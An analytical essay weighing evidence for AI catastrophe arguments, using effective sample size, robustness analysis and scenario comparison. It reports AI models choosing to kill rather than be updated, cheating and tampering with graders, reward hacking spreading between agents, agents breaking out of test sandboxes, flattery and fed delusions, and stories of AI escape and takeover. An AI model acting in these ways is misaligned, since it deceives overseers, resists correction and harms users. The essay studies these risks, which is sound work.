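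- In another of Anthropic's tests, models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged delusions in vulnerable people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wants to help and an AI with strange aims that usually coincide with helping will act alike in ordinary conditions, so we can only tell them apart in unusual ones. They compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors were good at passing on their genes, and only the invention of birth control revealed that this wasn't what they wanted.

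Barnett and his co-authors reply that the behaviour on the list is rare and that every item is recognisably human. Hitler was a person, and people cheat and flatter. They conclude that the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* called the question of alienness irrelevant, since a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else.

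The commenter has a point. Whether the behaviour is human or alien matters less for convergence than whether the six cases share a cause, and they might have several. Training on users' approval could explain both the flattery and the encouragement of delusions, while the Nazi posts may come more from imitating what people write online. The list also includes only the times when something went wrong, not how often researchers looked and found nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, explaining that Claude appears so often because Anthropic runs most of the relevant tests.

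Their best example is chatbots that encourage delusions. If you ask ChatGPT whether feeding someone's psychosis is harmful, it will say yes, yet it has fed users' psychosis over hours of conversation. This is direct evidence that an AI can know what people want and still do something else, which Gyges overlooks in the point about conveying values.

### Evidence has to be able to go both ways

Suppose a reader gives even odds to the theory that training regularly leaves AIs with unintended aims. In a difficult test, a model will misbehave with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it's false. If the model misbehaves, the reader's confidence in the theory should rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. If it behaves well, confidence should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.2. Before the test, the reader expects misbehaviour with probability 0.75, so their expected confidence afterwards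 is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, which equals the 0.5 they started with. Anyone who would count misbehaviour as support for the theory must therefore count good behaviour as evidence against it, and the more they expected misbehaviour, the more good behaviour should lower their confidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares can give little weight to everyday politeness without being inconsistent, since both theories predict it. Their position is weaker on tests in unusual conditions. Some Claude models resist attempts to retrain them to be harmful. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another page on the book's website, replies that this isn't strong evidence that the models care about real harmlessness, because a model that cared about some flawed substitute would resist too. That's true, but many flawed substitutes for helpfulness would also lead a model to cheat on a coding task,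 and so would confusion about what the user wants. If bad results under pressure count as support for the theory and good results count for almost nothing, it's fair to call the theory unfalsifiable.

Barnett and his co-authors compare the pessimists' reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That suspicion is absurd because we know from long experience that few colleagues are poisoners. Colleagues also haven't been repeatedly trained to seem generous. We have no comparable experience of AIs that could overpower us, so we can neither dismiss the same suspicion about them nor be confident in it.

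Sometimes a test of behaviour can't distinguish the theory that AIs are dangerous from the theory that they are safe, because a deceptively aligned AI may behave just like a well-meaning one until it has an opportunity to pursue its own goals. Good behaviour then neither refutes the first theory nor supports the second.

### What should happen before the end

Another commenter on the Forum replied to Barnett and his co-authors that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until AIs are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to be logical. The commenter also complained that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. But a logical argument about AI still has premises about how training works and what AIs tend to do, and we can check some of those now.

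Someone who can predict an endpoint but not the exact path to it can still predict some of what happens on the way. In the cup with 20 grams of ice and 200 grams of water at 80 degrees, the water has to cool by 8 degrees to melt the ice. Nobody can say where any molecule will be when half the ice has melted, but the water should be about 4 degrees cooler by then. If the thermometer still read 80, we would have reason to doubt the explanation. Similarly, if some cause pushes many different AIs towards catastrophe, it should already have effects that persist when the details change.

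| What researchers vary | If a common cause produces the behaviour | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It appears in models from most developers under the same test | It appears in one company's models and not in others |
| The model's size and ability | It persists or grows as models improve | It fades as models improve |
| The training method | It returns in some form after a change of method | One change of method removes it for good |
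| The wording and setting of the test | It survives a new story and new instructions | Deleting a sentence makes it disappear |
| The proposed cause | It rises and falls with that cause | It stays the same when the cause is absent |

The test in the last row is easy to neglect. If models seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, changing a model's final goal should have little effect on its power-seeking, but removing every advantage of having power should greatly reduce it. Without a test like this, researchers can't rule out other reasons for a recurring behaviour, such as stories about rebellious robots in the text that every company uses for training.

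If signs of bad aims fade as models become more capable, the models could have better aims or be better at hiding bad ones. A pessimist who would accept neither an increase nor a decrease in these signs as evidence against the theory should admit that this test can't support it either.

The same standard applies to good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. Helpfulness has therefore recurred across companies, model sizes and several generations of models, more reliably than any of the failures on their list. That's decent evidence that current methods push AIs towards helpfulness in ordinary conditions. Neither this evidence nor most of the evidence on the other side supports a conclusion about an AI that could take over.

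### Models from several companies

Anthropic's test of whether models would kill to avoid an update can be used to look for the same behavior in different companies' models. According to the book's website, nine out of ten models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and ChatGPT, showed a deliberate willingness to kill, or at least acted it out. Because these models come from different companies, one company's bad luck can't explain the result.

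It is less than ten separate pieces of evidence, though. Companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, and in this case they all faced a scenario that Anthropic wrote. If each pair of results has a correlation of r, then n results tell us as much about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, ten models are worth fewer than two independent ones. With r at 0.2, they are worth between three and four.

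How much this matters depends on the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares predict catastrophe if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, so models that share those techniques are the right ones to study. But studying them can't show whether the behaviour would survive a change of technique, which we need to know to prevent catastrophe.

Some tests also encourage the behaviour they are meant to detect. The outside testers who found so much scheming in the early Claude Opus 4 had given it instructions that invited that kind of reasoning. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the final version, but still more common than in its earlier models. The company could train most of the behaviour away within one model, which suggests that it depends on local details, but more of it came back with the next, more capable model, which is evidence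 against that.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Over seven days, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating on every task in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking, and they spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the results. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary of METR's report by Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, 700 agents joined the attack and they exchanged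 more than 70,000 messages and files.

The 1,200 agents described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* count as roughly one event when assessing convergence, because they were not independent. One commenter pointed out that a single model was responsible for 95 percent of the activity. The agents were also taking the same test and reading each other's messages. Even with a correlation of only 0.2, the formula for effective sample size makes 1,200 agents equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and the true correlation was surely higher.

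Even so, the agents didn't all act alike. One concluded that another agent was doing something malicious and kept away from it. One that had taken part in the attack vetoed a plan to deceive people directly. If copies of the same model on the same task can differ this much, some of what happened depended on small things, such as which messages an agent read first.

The evaluation itself may have been one of the causes. It instructed the agents to hack, and METR and Redwood estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets were impossible to break into in the intended way. Another commenter argued that impossible tasks are among the most reliable ways to make AIs cheat and wanted OpenAI and others to retire the evaluation. To apply the replacement test, we could give the same agents a version of the evaluation in which every task has a solution. If the cheating stopped, that would be only partly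 reassuring, because ordinary work also contains impossible tasks.

Evidence from other companies is more useful than a larger number of agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had disregarded signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) report break-ins by Meta's and Google's models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*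 reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

This is fairly strong evidence that current AIs, whoever built them, tend to pursue a task beyond the limits people set. But only a description that broad covers all the cases. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs to fool a scoring program, whereas Anthropic found models that behaved recklessly but hid nothing. Three possible causes would each explain some of the incidents, and they call for different remedies: a general tendency to cheat, a belief that nothing in a simulation matters, and a habit of following instructions too literally.

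METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motives lay behind the worst ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. That would test the last row of the table. The investigation at OpenAI couldn't do this. The commenters noted that the investigators had seven set questions, none of which covered whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't run the main model again, and they relied on related OpenAI models to read the transcripts.

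A LessWrong moderator wrote in the same discussion that people had predicted all this long ago, at least in outline: capable agents that work backwards from a dull goal, cooperate, deceive and ignore what the people who set the task wanted. The moderator admitted to making no accurate predictions about the details. The people who predicted the outline deserve some credit, since anyone who expected AIs to remain passive tools was wrong. But the incidents do little to decide between the pessimists and people who also expected capable, unruly AIs but thought we would keep control of them.

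None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and people noticed them. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and cut off its researchers' access to it. So far, the incidents have ended in recovery. Yudkowsky and Soares would object, correctly, that these AIs couldn't have won. But that means the incidents can support only their premises about what AIs tend to do, not their claim that people will fail to stop them.

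### Cheating that spreads

Laboratory experiments can vary the details one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions for each beforehand. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. He forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

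Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work, and once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
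| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models from other developers, so it doesn't depend on size or on one company. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This exception counts against a universal tendency, and if the model's training explains it, other companies could copy what worked. It is too early to conclude that Anthropic has solved the problem, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's.

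The count of 20,111 agents in these experiments calls for the same caution as the 1,200 at OpenAI. About 80 percent were runs of gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid counted each agent once for every round it played. The large numbers make the results for that model very precise but add much less to what we know about AI in general.

Some changes in the details made little difference. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Other changes mattered a great deal. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't see the sentence. When a record without labels contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after a second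 warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Cheating spread in both tightly clustered and randomly linked networks. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Someone who had run only one of the problems would have concluded either that one cheater is enough to corrupt a large network or that such networks are immune, depending on the problem. Like the one flask of Lenski's bacteria that evolved to eat citrate, this result is a reason to be cautious about any claim that rests on a single setting.

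The cause is uncertain too. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the team's record showed the approach was acceptable. For gpt-4.1, a note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 percent. So the agents may have treated acceptance as permission and misjudged what people wanted, even though the rule was in their instructions. Or they may have just picked up a method that worked from the record. Neither explanation involves a wish for power. A model that fakes a test result may have something in common with one that would seize a power station, but these experiments don't measure how much.

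### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Competition acts on companies and governments, so we can't learn much about it from tests on models. The nearest thing to a repeated experiment is a game called Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and the teams choose policies and research projects without knowing the others' choices. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

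In the games, the companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. China sometimes blockaded or invaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, but such disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it. No team ever delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

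The 43 games weren't independent trials of that choice. If they had been, zero delays would let us say with 95 percent confidence that teams delay less than about 7 percent of the time, because 0.93^43 is roughly 0.04. But three people facilitated them all, compared notes as they went, helped to design the game and then wrote the paper, which acknowledges that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the games. Most players came from the same few circles, and the rules reward whoever gets ahead. The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first, so a race in these games is partly a result of the design.

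Players in a game also lose nothing when the game's world ends, and the session is about to finish anyway. OpenAI's managers had a business to protect when they deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Deactivating it was a smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead in a race for the most powerful technology in history, but it suggests that players may be more reckless than the people they imitate.

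The games are better evidence about the race than about its outcome. Once a team releases its most advanced AI, the facilitator usually rolls dice to decide whether it's safe, with odds that depend partly on how much safety research the teams have done. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in nearly every game where the two powers raced or struck a hasty deal, humanity's survival depended on such a roll. The designers therefore supplied the chance of catastrophe, and playing more games wouldn't show whether they had it right.

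Players' actions before the dice roll varied more. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and were most likely when the rivals recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check each other's compliance. The few agreements to slow down often broke down when someone secretly defected, and a change of president in the United States could undo years of diplomacy.

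In 2023 the designers added a menu of policies for governing advanced AI, drawn from recent research, but the 43 games exclude the sessions that used it. Comparing games with and without the menu would be more informative than studying either set alone. If companies still raced and governments still reacted too late with the menu available, it would be harder to blame the pattern on players' failure to think of better policies. If they didn't, a few pages of suggestions would have changed an outcome that had looked inevitable.

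## How to build a case that does not depend on one story

Someone who believes that many paths lead to an AI catastrophe could write several stories and check whether they all end the same way. Ecologists do something similar with mathematical models, which they call robustness analysis. They have argued with philosophers for decades about how much it proves.

The method comes from the biologist Richard Levins's 1966 paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins wrote that a faithful model of several species living and evolving together might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. So ecologists use simplified models, all of them partly false, and can't be sure whether a result comes from nature or from the simplifications. Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that simplify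 it differently but share one biological assumption. If they all give similar results, Levins accepted what they agree on as "the intersection of independent lies," since it is unlikely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

### What agreement between models shows

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) explains the method with a model of predators and prey. The prey multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m, while a measures how easily predators catch prey and b how efficiently they turn prey into young. Averaged over time, there are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that kills both lowers r and raises m, so the predators become rarer and the prey more common. A farmer who sprays a pest along with the insects that eat it can therefore end up with more of the pest. For example, if r is 0.5, m is 0.2, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, there are 50 predators and 200 prey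 on average. If spraying changes r to 0.4 and m to 0.3, the averages become 40 and 300.

The same model predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever. That prediction fails once we add a limit on how many prey the land can support, but the pesticide result still holds. It also holds if we limit how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg divides the method into four steps. We look for a result that varied models share, find the common structure that produces it, work out what that structure corresponds to in the world, and identify which conditions would stop the structure from producing the result. We can then claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. To apply this claim to a real field, we still have to show that the insects there fit the structure and that nothing else interferes.

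Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, the philosopher who described equilibrium explanation, criticized the method in 1993. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, because it may come from a shared mistake. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their verdict that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

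Levins had already given an example of this. Two different models implied that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average. In both, a high growth rate also had the unintended effect of making an overcrowded population crash faster. The result can reverse if something from outside kills a fixed share p of the animals. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support and r is the growth rate. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a species settles at 500 animals when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

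Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most models combine a core, which the modeller wants to test, with a variable part added for convenience, so they are neither simply true nor simply false. If the core produces the same result with every plausible variable part, the result depends on the core. Whether the core is true is a matter for observation. I think this reply works, but it also limits what the method can do. A wider range of models can make us more confident about what follows from the core, but it gives us no reason to believe the core itself.

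### From models to stories

Agreement still feels like stronger evidence than this. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, traces the feeling to a false analogy between models and measuring instruments. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, you probably weigh 300 pounds, because your weight would cause all of the readings and it would be very strange for every scale to be wrong by the same amount. The real world doesn't cause models' results in this way, so the truth of a result doesn't explain why several false models agree on it.

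Stories are even less like scales than equations are, because a writer can choose how a story ends but not what follows from an equation.

The stories may also differ in their details but share the assumptions that need testing. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they tried to emphasise that Sable, the AI in their story, has many options and that the plot arbitrarily follows one of them. Choosing another option would change what the AI does but keep the lone AI, the company and the unsuspecting officials. Even a hundred versions of Sable's plan would therefore not show whether the argument depends on those shared assumptions.

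The stories should differ on points people disagree about, and someone who doubts the conclusion should write part of them. For instance, a pessimist could write up to the point where a company catches its AI cheating, then hand the story to an optimist. If the optimist can't find a believable way to avoid catastrophe, we learn more than if a pessimist had failed to find one.

### A procedure

Here is one way to turn this into a method for arguments about AI:

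1. Fix the endpoint, including how long it has to last.
2. State the cause that is supposed to push different paths towards it.
3. List the main branch points, such as fast or slow progress, one dominant AI or many, closed or open development, and weak or strong regulation.
4. Change these one at a time, and then several together.
5. Record which assumptions every path to the endpoint still needs.
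6. Name the conditions that would block all the paths.
7. Say whether the conclusion is about all paths, most paths or enough paths to matter, and what it takes for granted.
8. Say what evidence would lower the estimate.

Changing one branch point at a time, which amounts to repeating the replacement test, can miss large effects that appear only when several branch points change together. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40 percent with fast progress and weak regulation, 35 percent if either progress is slower or regulation is stronger, and 5 percent if both change. Someone who tried the changes separately would conclude that neither makes much difference. The combined effect is much larger because a regulator needs both the power to act and enough time to use it.

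Four branch points with two options each give 16 combinations, and three stories can cover at most three of them. An author who claims that most paths end badly also has to address the others and how likely each of the 16 is.

### Losing control of advanced AI

We can illustrate the procedure with the claim that humans will permanently lose control of advanced AI. This means people can no longer stop or change what AIs do in important matters and have no realistic way to regain that ability. They may still be alive and even rich.

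The escape story is roughly the Sable story without its details. In it, progress is sudden, and one company, working in secret under weak rules, trains an AI far more capable than any other, with aims that nobody intended. The AI copies itself to computers elsewhere and gathers power before anyone understands what is happening.

In the patching story, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a gradual alternative to their own plot. In it, progress takes decades, and many companies develop AIs in secret, again under weak rules. Engineers patch each fault as it appears, until the AIs are able to act together to shut people out and they do so.

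In the delegation story, people lose their influence little by little, a route described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). Here too progress is slow and there are many AIs, but anyone can download a good one, regulation is strong, and the AIs do as they are told. Companies and public agencies hand over one decision after another because the AIs decide better. Thirty years later, no ministry or power company can work without them, and the people who once knew how have retired. Even the regulator depends on AIs to detect violations. Voters can elect a government that promises to reverse this, but the government has no way to do it.

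A success story can start from the same conditions as the delegation story: slow progress, many AIs, open development and strong regulation. This success story draws on *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay that the alignment researcher Boaz Barak published in July 2026. In it, AIs still misbehave, but other AIs check their work and report what they find. Courts, legislators and journalists have models as good as the government's. Barak hopes for both safeguards, and we can add a rule that every essential service must run without AI for one week each year. A hospital that fails its test week takes some of the work back from AI.

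| Is it part of the story? | Escape | Patching | Delegation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is sudden | Yes | No | No | No |
| One AI dominates | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIs act together on aims nobody intended | Yes, as copies | Yes | No | No |
| AIs can do most of the work that gives people power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs have access to what they need for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but people can withdraw it |
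| People fail to correct their mistakes in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can't recover control afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Four assumptions remain in all three bad stories: AIs are very capable, they have wide access, people don't correct their mistakes in time, and people don't recover afterwards. The last two nearly repeat the endpoint, because people who corrected their mistakes in time or recovered afterwards would not have lost control permanently. The first two are substantive claims about the world, but they are also true in the success story, so they can't explain why things go wrong.

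The delegation and success stories agree on all four branch points but end differently. In the success story, people keep the ability to notice mistakes and take work back from AIs. The case for convergence therefore depends on finding a cause that destroys this ability in many different circumstances.

The three bad stories don't have a single cause of that kind. In the escape and patching stories, the AIs have aims that give them a reason to hide their mistakes and resist correction. In the delegation story, competition causes the damage. All three stories share a weak point, but two different causes put pressure on it.

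Changing the assumptions of the escape story shows how widely each cause of catastrophe applies. With slower progress, people get practice on weaker systems. If there are many AIs, a takeover requires them to cooperate, or at least not to stop each other. With open development, the AI doesn't need to escape, but people defending against it also have good models. Under strong regulation, the AI or whoever is running it has to find somewhere the rules don't apply. Any one of these changes alone leaves a believable path to disaster. All four together remove almost all of the escape story, leaving delegation as the main danger. Strong regulation can reduce that danger too, by binding every competitor equally, unless the regulators can't do their work without AI.

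None of the three paths would lead to catastrophe if AI permanently stopped improving before it could do most of the work that gives people power, or if people kept a tested ability to withdraw AIs' authority and manage without them. Solving alignment would block the escape and patching paths, but not the delegation path, where the AIs are already obedient.

If AIs become this capable, the stories support the claim that enough paths lead to a permanent loss of control for the danger to matter. They don't support the claim that most paths do, because they give no reason to think the success story is less likely than the delegation story. They also don't support any conclusion about extinction.

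Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that the AIs in the success story are unrealistically easy to align. These AIs do still misbehave, but they are easy to monitor, and a pessimist could fairly call that a version of the same assumption. Researchers can at least test it. The estimate should fall if AI monitors keep reporting other AIs as both become more capable, or if organisations that have relied on AI for years can take the work back. It should rise if hospitals start asking to skip their test week.

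### Two recent attempts

In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki ask, without telling a detailed story, how AI could contribute to any of three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence. They insist on a separate argument for every step from an initial failure to one of these endpoints. Evidence that an AI can cause a serious accident doesn't show that the accident would spread, or that people could never recover if it did. They also require a separate argument for permanence, since a society that hasn't recovered after fifty years may still recover later.

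They are just as careful with probabilities. Let p be the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q the chance that humanity then avoids all three endpoints. The total danger is

p × (1 − Q) + the chance of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe.

If p is 10 percent, Q is 80 percent and the last term is 3 percent, the total is 5 percent, and someone who considers only sudden disasters will miss more than half of it. A good safeguard can look bad in this formula because it can lower Q. Of the 10 percentage points of catastrophe, 8 are recoverable and 2 are permanent. A safeguard that prevents 5 of the recoverable points leaves 3 recoverable and 2 permanent, so Q falls from 80 to 60 percent, even though p has halved and the permanent risk has not grown.

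Judged by the procedure, the paper covers the endpoint and the conditions that would block a path very well, but it is weaker on which assumptions every path needs. It gives a schematic formula for each of four routes to catastrophe: an AI with the wrong aims, people who misuse AI, careless organisations, and competitive pressure. Capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards appear in all four formulas, and the AI's autonomy appears only in the first. That matches the table above fairly well. But the paper's authors chose the factors rather than deriving them, and they warn that leaving a factor out doesn't show it's irrelevant. The agreement between the four formulas is therefore open to Orzack and Sober's objection.

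The paper also doesn't commit to a cause. The closest it comes is a gap between what AIs can do and what people can control, but it adds that this gap has no agreed scale, that a widening gap might still be safe, and that a constant one might already be dangerous. These points are correct, but they don't establish whether most paths end badly, or even whether enough of them do. The paper's stated aim is to organise the question, not to estimate the answer.

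Barak's essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* asks readers to imagine that in the next decade or so, the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and to work out how. It describes five families of answers. In the first four, people use AI to cause a catastrophe, AIs escape human control, a few people take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones. The fifth, which Barak calls a "hot mess", has no single cause.

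The essay gives an example of such a mess. People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withdraws the newest models from the public, while the laboratories and the security services keep using them. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

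Barak guesses that if things do go badly, they will go badly in this way. That's reasonable, given how much people tend to underestimate the "other" category. But the guess is about which bad future we would get, not how likely a bad future is. For example, if a fifth of all futures are bad and half of those are messes, the chance of a mess is 10 percent. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

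The essay doesn't fix an endpoint either. A nuclear war between two governments in full control of their AIs would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't be a loss of control over AI, and neither would a coup by people who own obedient AIs. Adding the five families together would support the claim that the future could be terrible in some way, which few people dispute. Barak instead uses the families to compare defences, and it helps that they are so different.

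### Advice for sceptics

Making fun of the maths problems Sable is given has little effect on the estimate. Even a proof that progress will be slow would rule out only one of the three bad stories above. A sceptic can do more by attacking an assumption that all three share, or by finding a cause that makes safety robust.

Weakening an assumption that several stories share can reduce the estimated risk more than ruling out one story entirely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AIs will at some point try to take control, and independently a 40 percent chance that people will start drifting into the delegation story. In each case, attempts to correct the problem fail half of the time. The chance of losing control is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If a sceptic shows that AIs will never try to take control, the chance falls to 20 percent. If the sceptic instead shows that correction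 fails only a quarter of the time, it falls to about 17 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is useful to find out what the stories have in common.

Barak suggests that robust safety could come from "bounded misalignment". Current models cut corners, misread instructions and cheat, but their failures relate to the task they were given. They don't pretend to work on it while pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. If that continues, an AI whose task is to monitor another AI may do the job badly, but it won't secretly help that AI, and adding more monitors will help. Three independent monitors that each catch 80 percent of failures will together miss fewer than 1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all the monitors would side with the AI they are watching, they will miss about 11 percent, and adding a hundred more monitors couldn't bring that below 10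 percent.

There is some evidence for this. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat it saw. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to do well on their test, which is the kind of failure Barak describes. Hundreds of them also worked together, but they had all been given the same task, so we can't tell from the incident whether an AI assigned to stop them would have joined in. Barak concedes that the essay neither defines bounded misalignment precisely nor shows that it will last.

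The essay also argues that as AIs help build their successors, misalignment will either grow or shrink, because staying the same would take a remarkable coincidence. A 10 percent fall with each generation would leave about 35 percent of it after ten generations, while a 10 percent rise would multiply it by 2.6. I'm not convinced that these are the only possibilities, because feedback can also hold something steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If companies fix misbehaviour only until customers stop complaining, misalignment could settle at a level that customers tolerate, which might or might not be safe.

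Sienicki and Sienicki's short proof shows what another kind of reassurance would require. Suppose an AI scores every possible plan, and each score is within ε of the plan's true value to us. Then the plan it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because the best plan's true value is at most ε above its score, while the plan the AI picks scores at least as high and has a true value at most ε below its own score. If the error is at most 3 points on a 100-point scale, we lose at most 6. So slightly wrong values needn't be disastrous. But the limit on the error has to hold for every plan the AI could choose, including strange, untested ones, and those are the plans pessimists worry about.

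A sceptic's reason for expecting no catastrophe has to hold when the story changes, just as a pessimist's reason for expecting one does. Bounded misalignment, for example, fits the patching story best. If progress is sudden, evidence from today's models may not apply to the new one. If development is open, somebody can run a model without monitors. In the delegation story, the monitors have nothing to report because every AI is doing what it was told.

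A sceptic needs a different cause for that story, and democratic politics is the obvious candidate. Barak points out that dislike of AI unites American voters of both parties, and argues that a government facing widespread economic pain would have to respond. Barak would also give courts, legislators and the press strong AIs of their own. Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector could read secret files and then have its memory of them erased. All this could make correction reliable in cases of ordinary economic harm. It is less reassuring if AI has made most people comfortable, since voters may not object to losing a power they have stopped using.

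### What only a story can supply

Suppose an author does all this and shows, without relying on any particular story, that people will probably lose control of advanced AI unless they change course. What practical steps should people take first?

Levins's best result had a similar problem. He found that changing weather, patchy surroundings and several other conditions all push species towards broader ways of living by making the environment more uncertain. An ecologist can therefore often ignore the details and work with uncertainty alone. But because many conditions produce the same uncertainty, the ecologist can't tell from it which of them was responsible. People's ability to correct AI is similar. Many different events could weaken it, so we could know that it has weakened without knowing which of them happened, when the weakening began or what to repair.

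The general argument loses information, most clearly about timing. It would be the same whether each of the three bad stories took three years or sixty. The difference matters to governments because with three years they would have to rely on the inspectors, laws and laboratories that already exist, while sixty years is long enough to train a new generation of inspectors. AI 2027 was wrong about the pace of several developments, but it gave dates, so its authors could measure the error and adjust.

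Detailed stories also help people know what to watch for. In the escape story, a company might notice that it can no longer follow its AI's reasoning. In the patching story, new kinds of misbehaviour might start to appear faster than engineers can fix the old ones. In the delegation story, an agency might find that nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, a sign that someone watching for a rogue AI could easily miss. In Barak's mess, the public learns how capable the secret models are only because one or two of them act in the outside world without permission.

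The choice of defences depends on the story even more. Limiting the best models to a few trusted organisations makes sense if the worry is terrorists with AI, but those organisations are the problem if the worry is that a few people will seize power. Barak prefers wide access with close monitoring, plus narrow restrictions aimed at measured risks. In one example from the essay, a North Korean intelligence officer considers using an American model for a secret plan. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but might be killed if the request exposes the plan. Monitoring deters only people who have something to hide from the company that runs the model, and it doesn't cover models they can download and run themselves.

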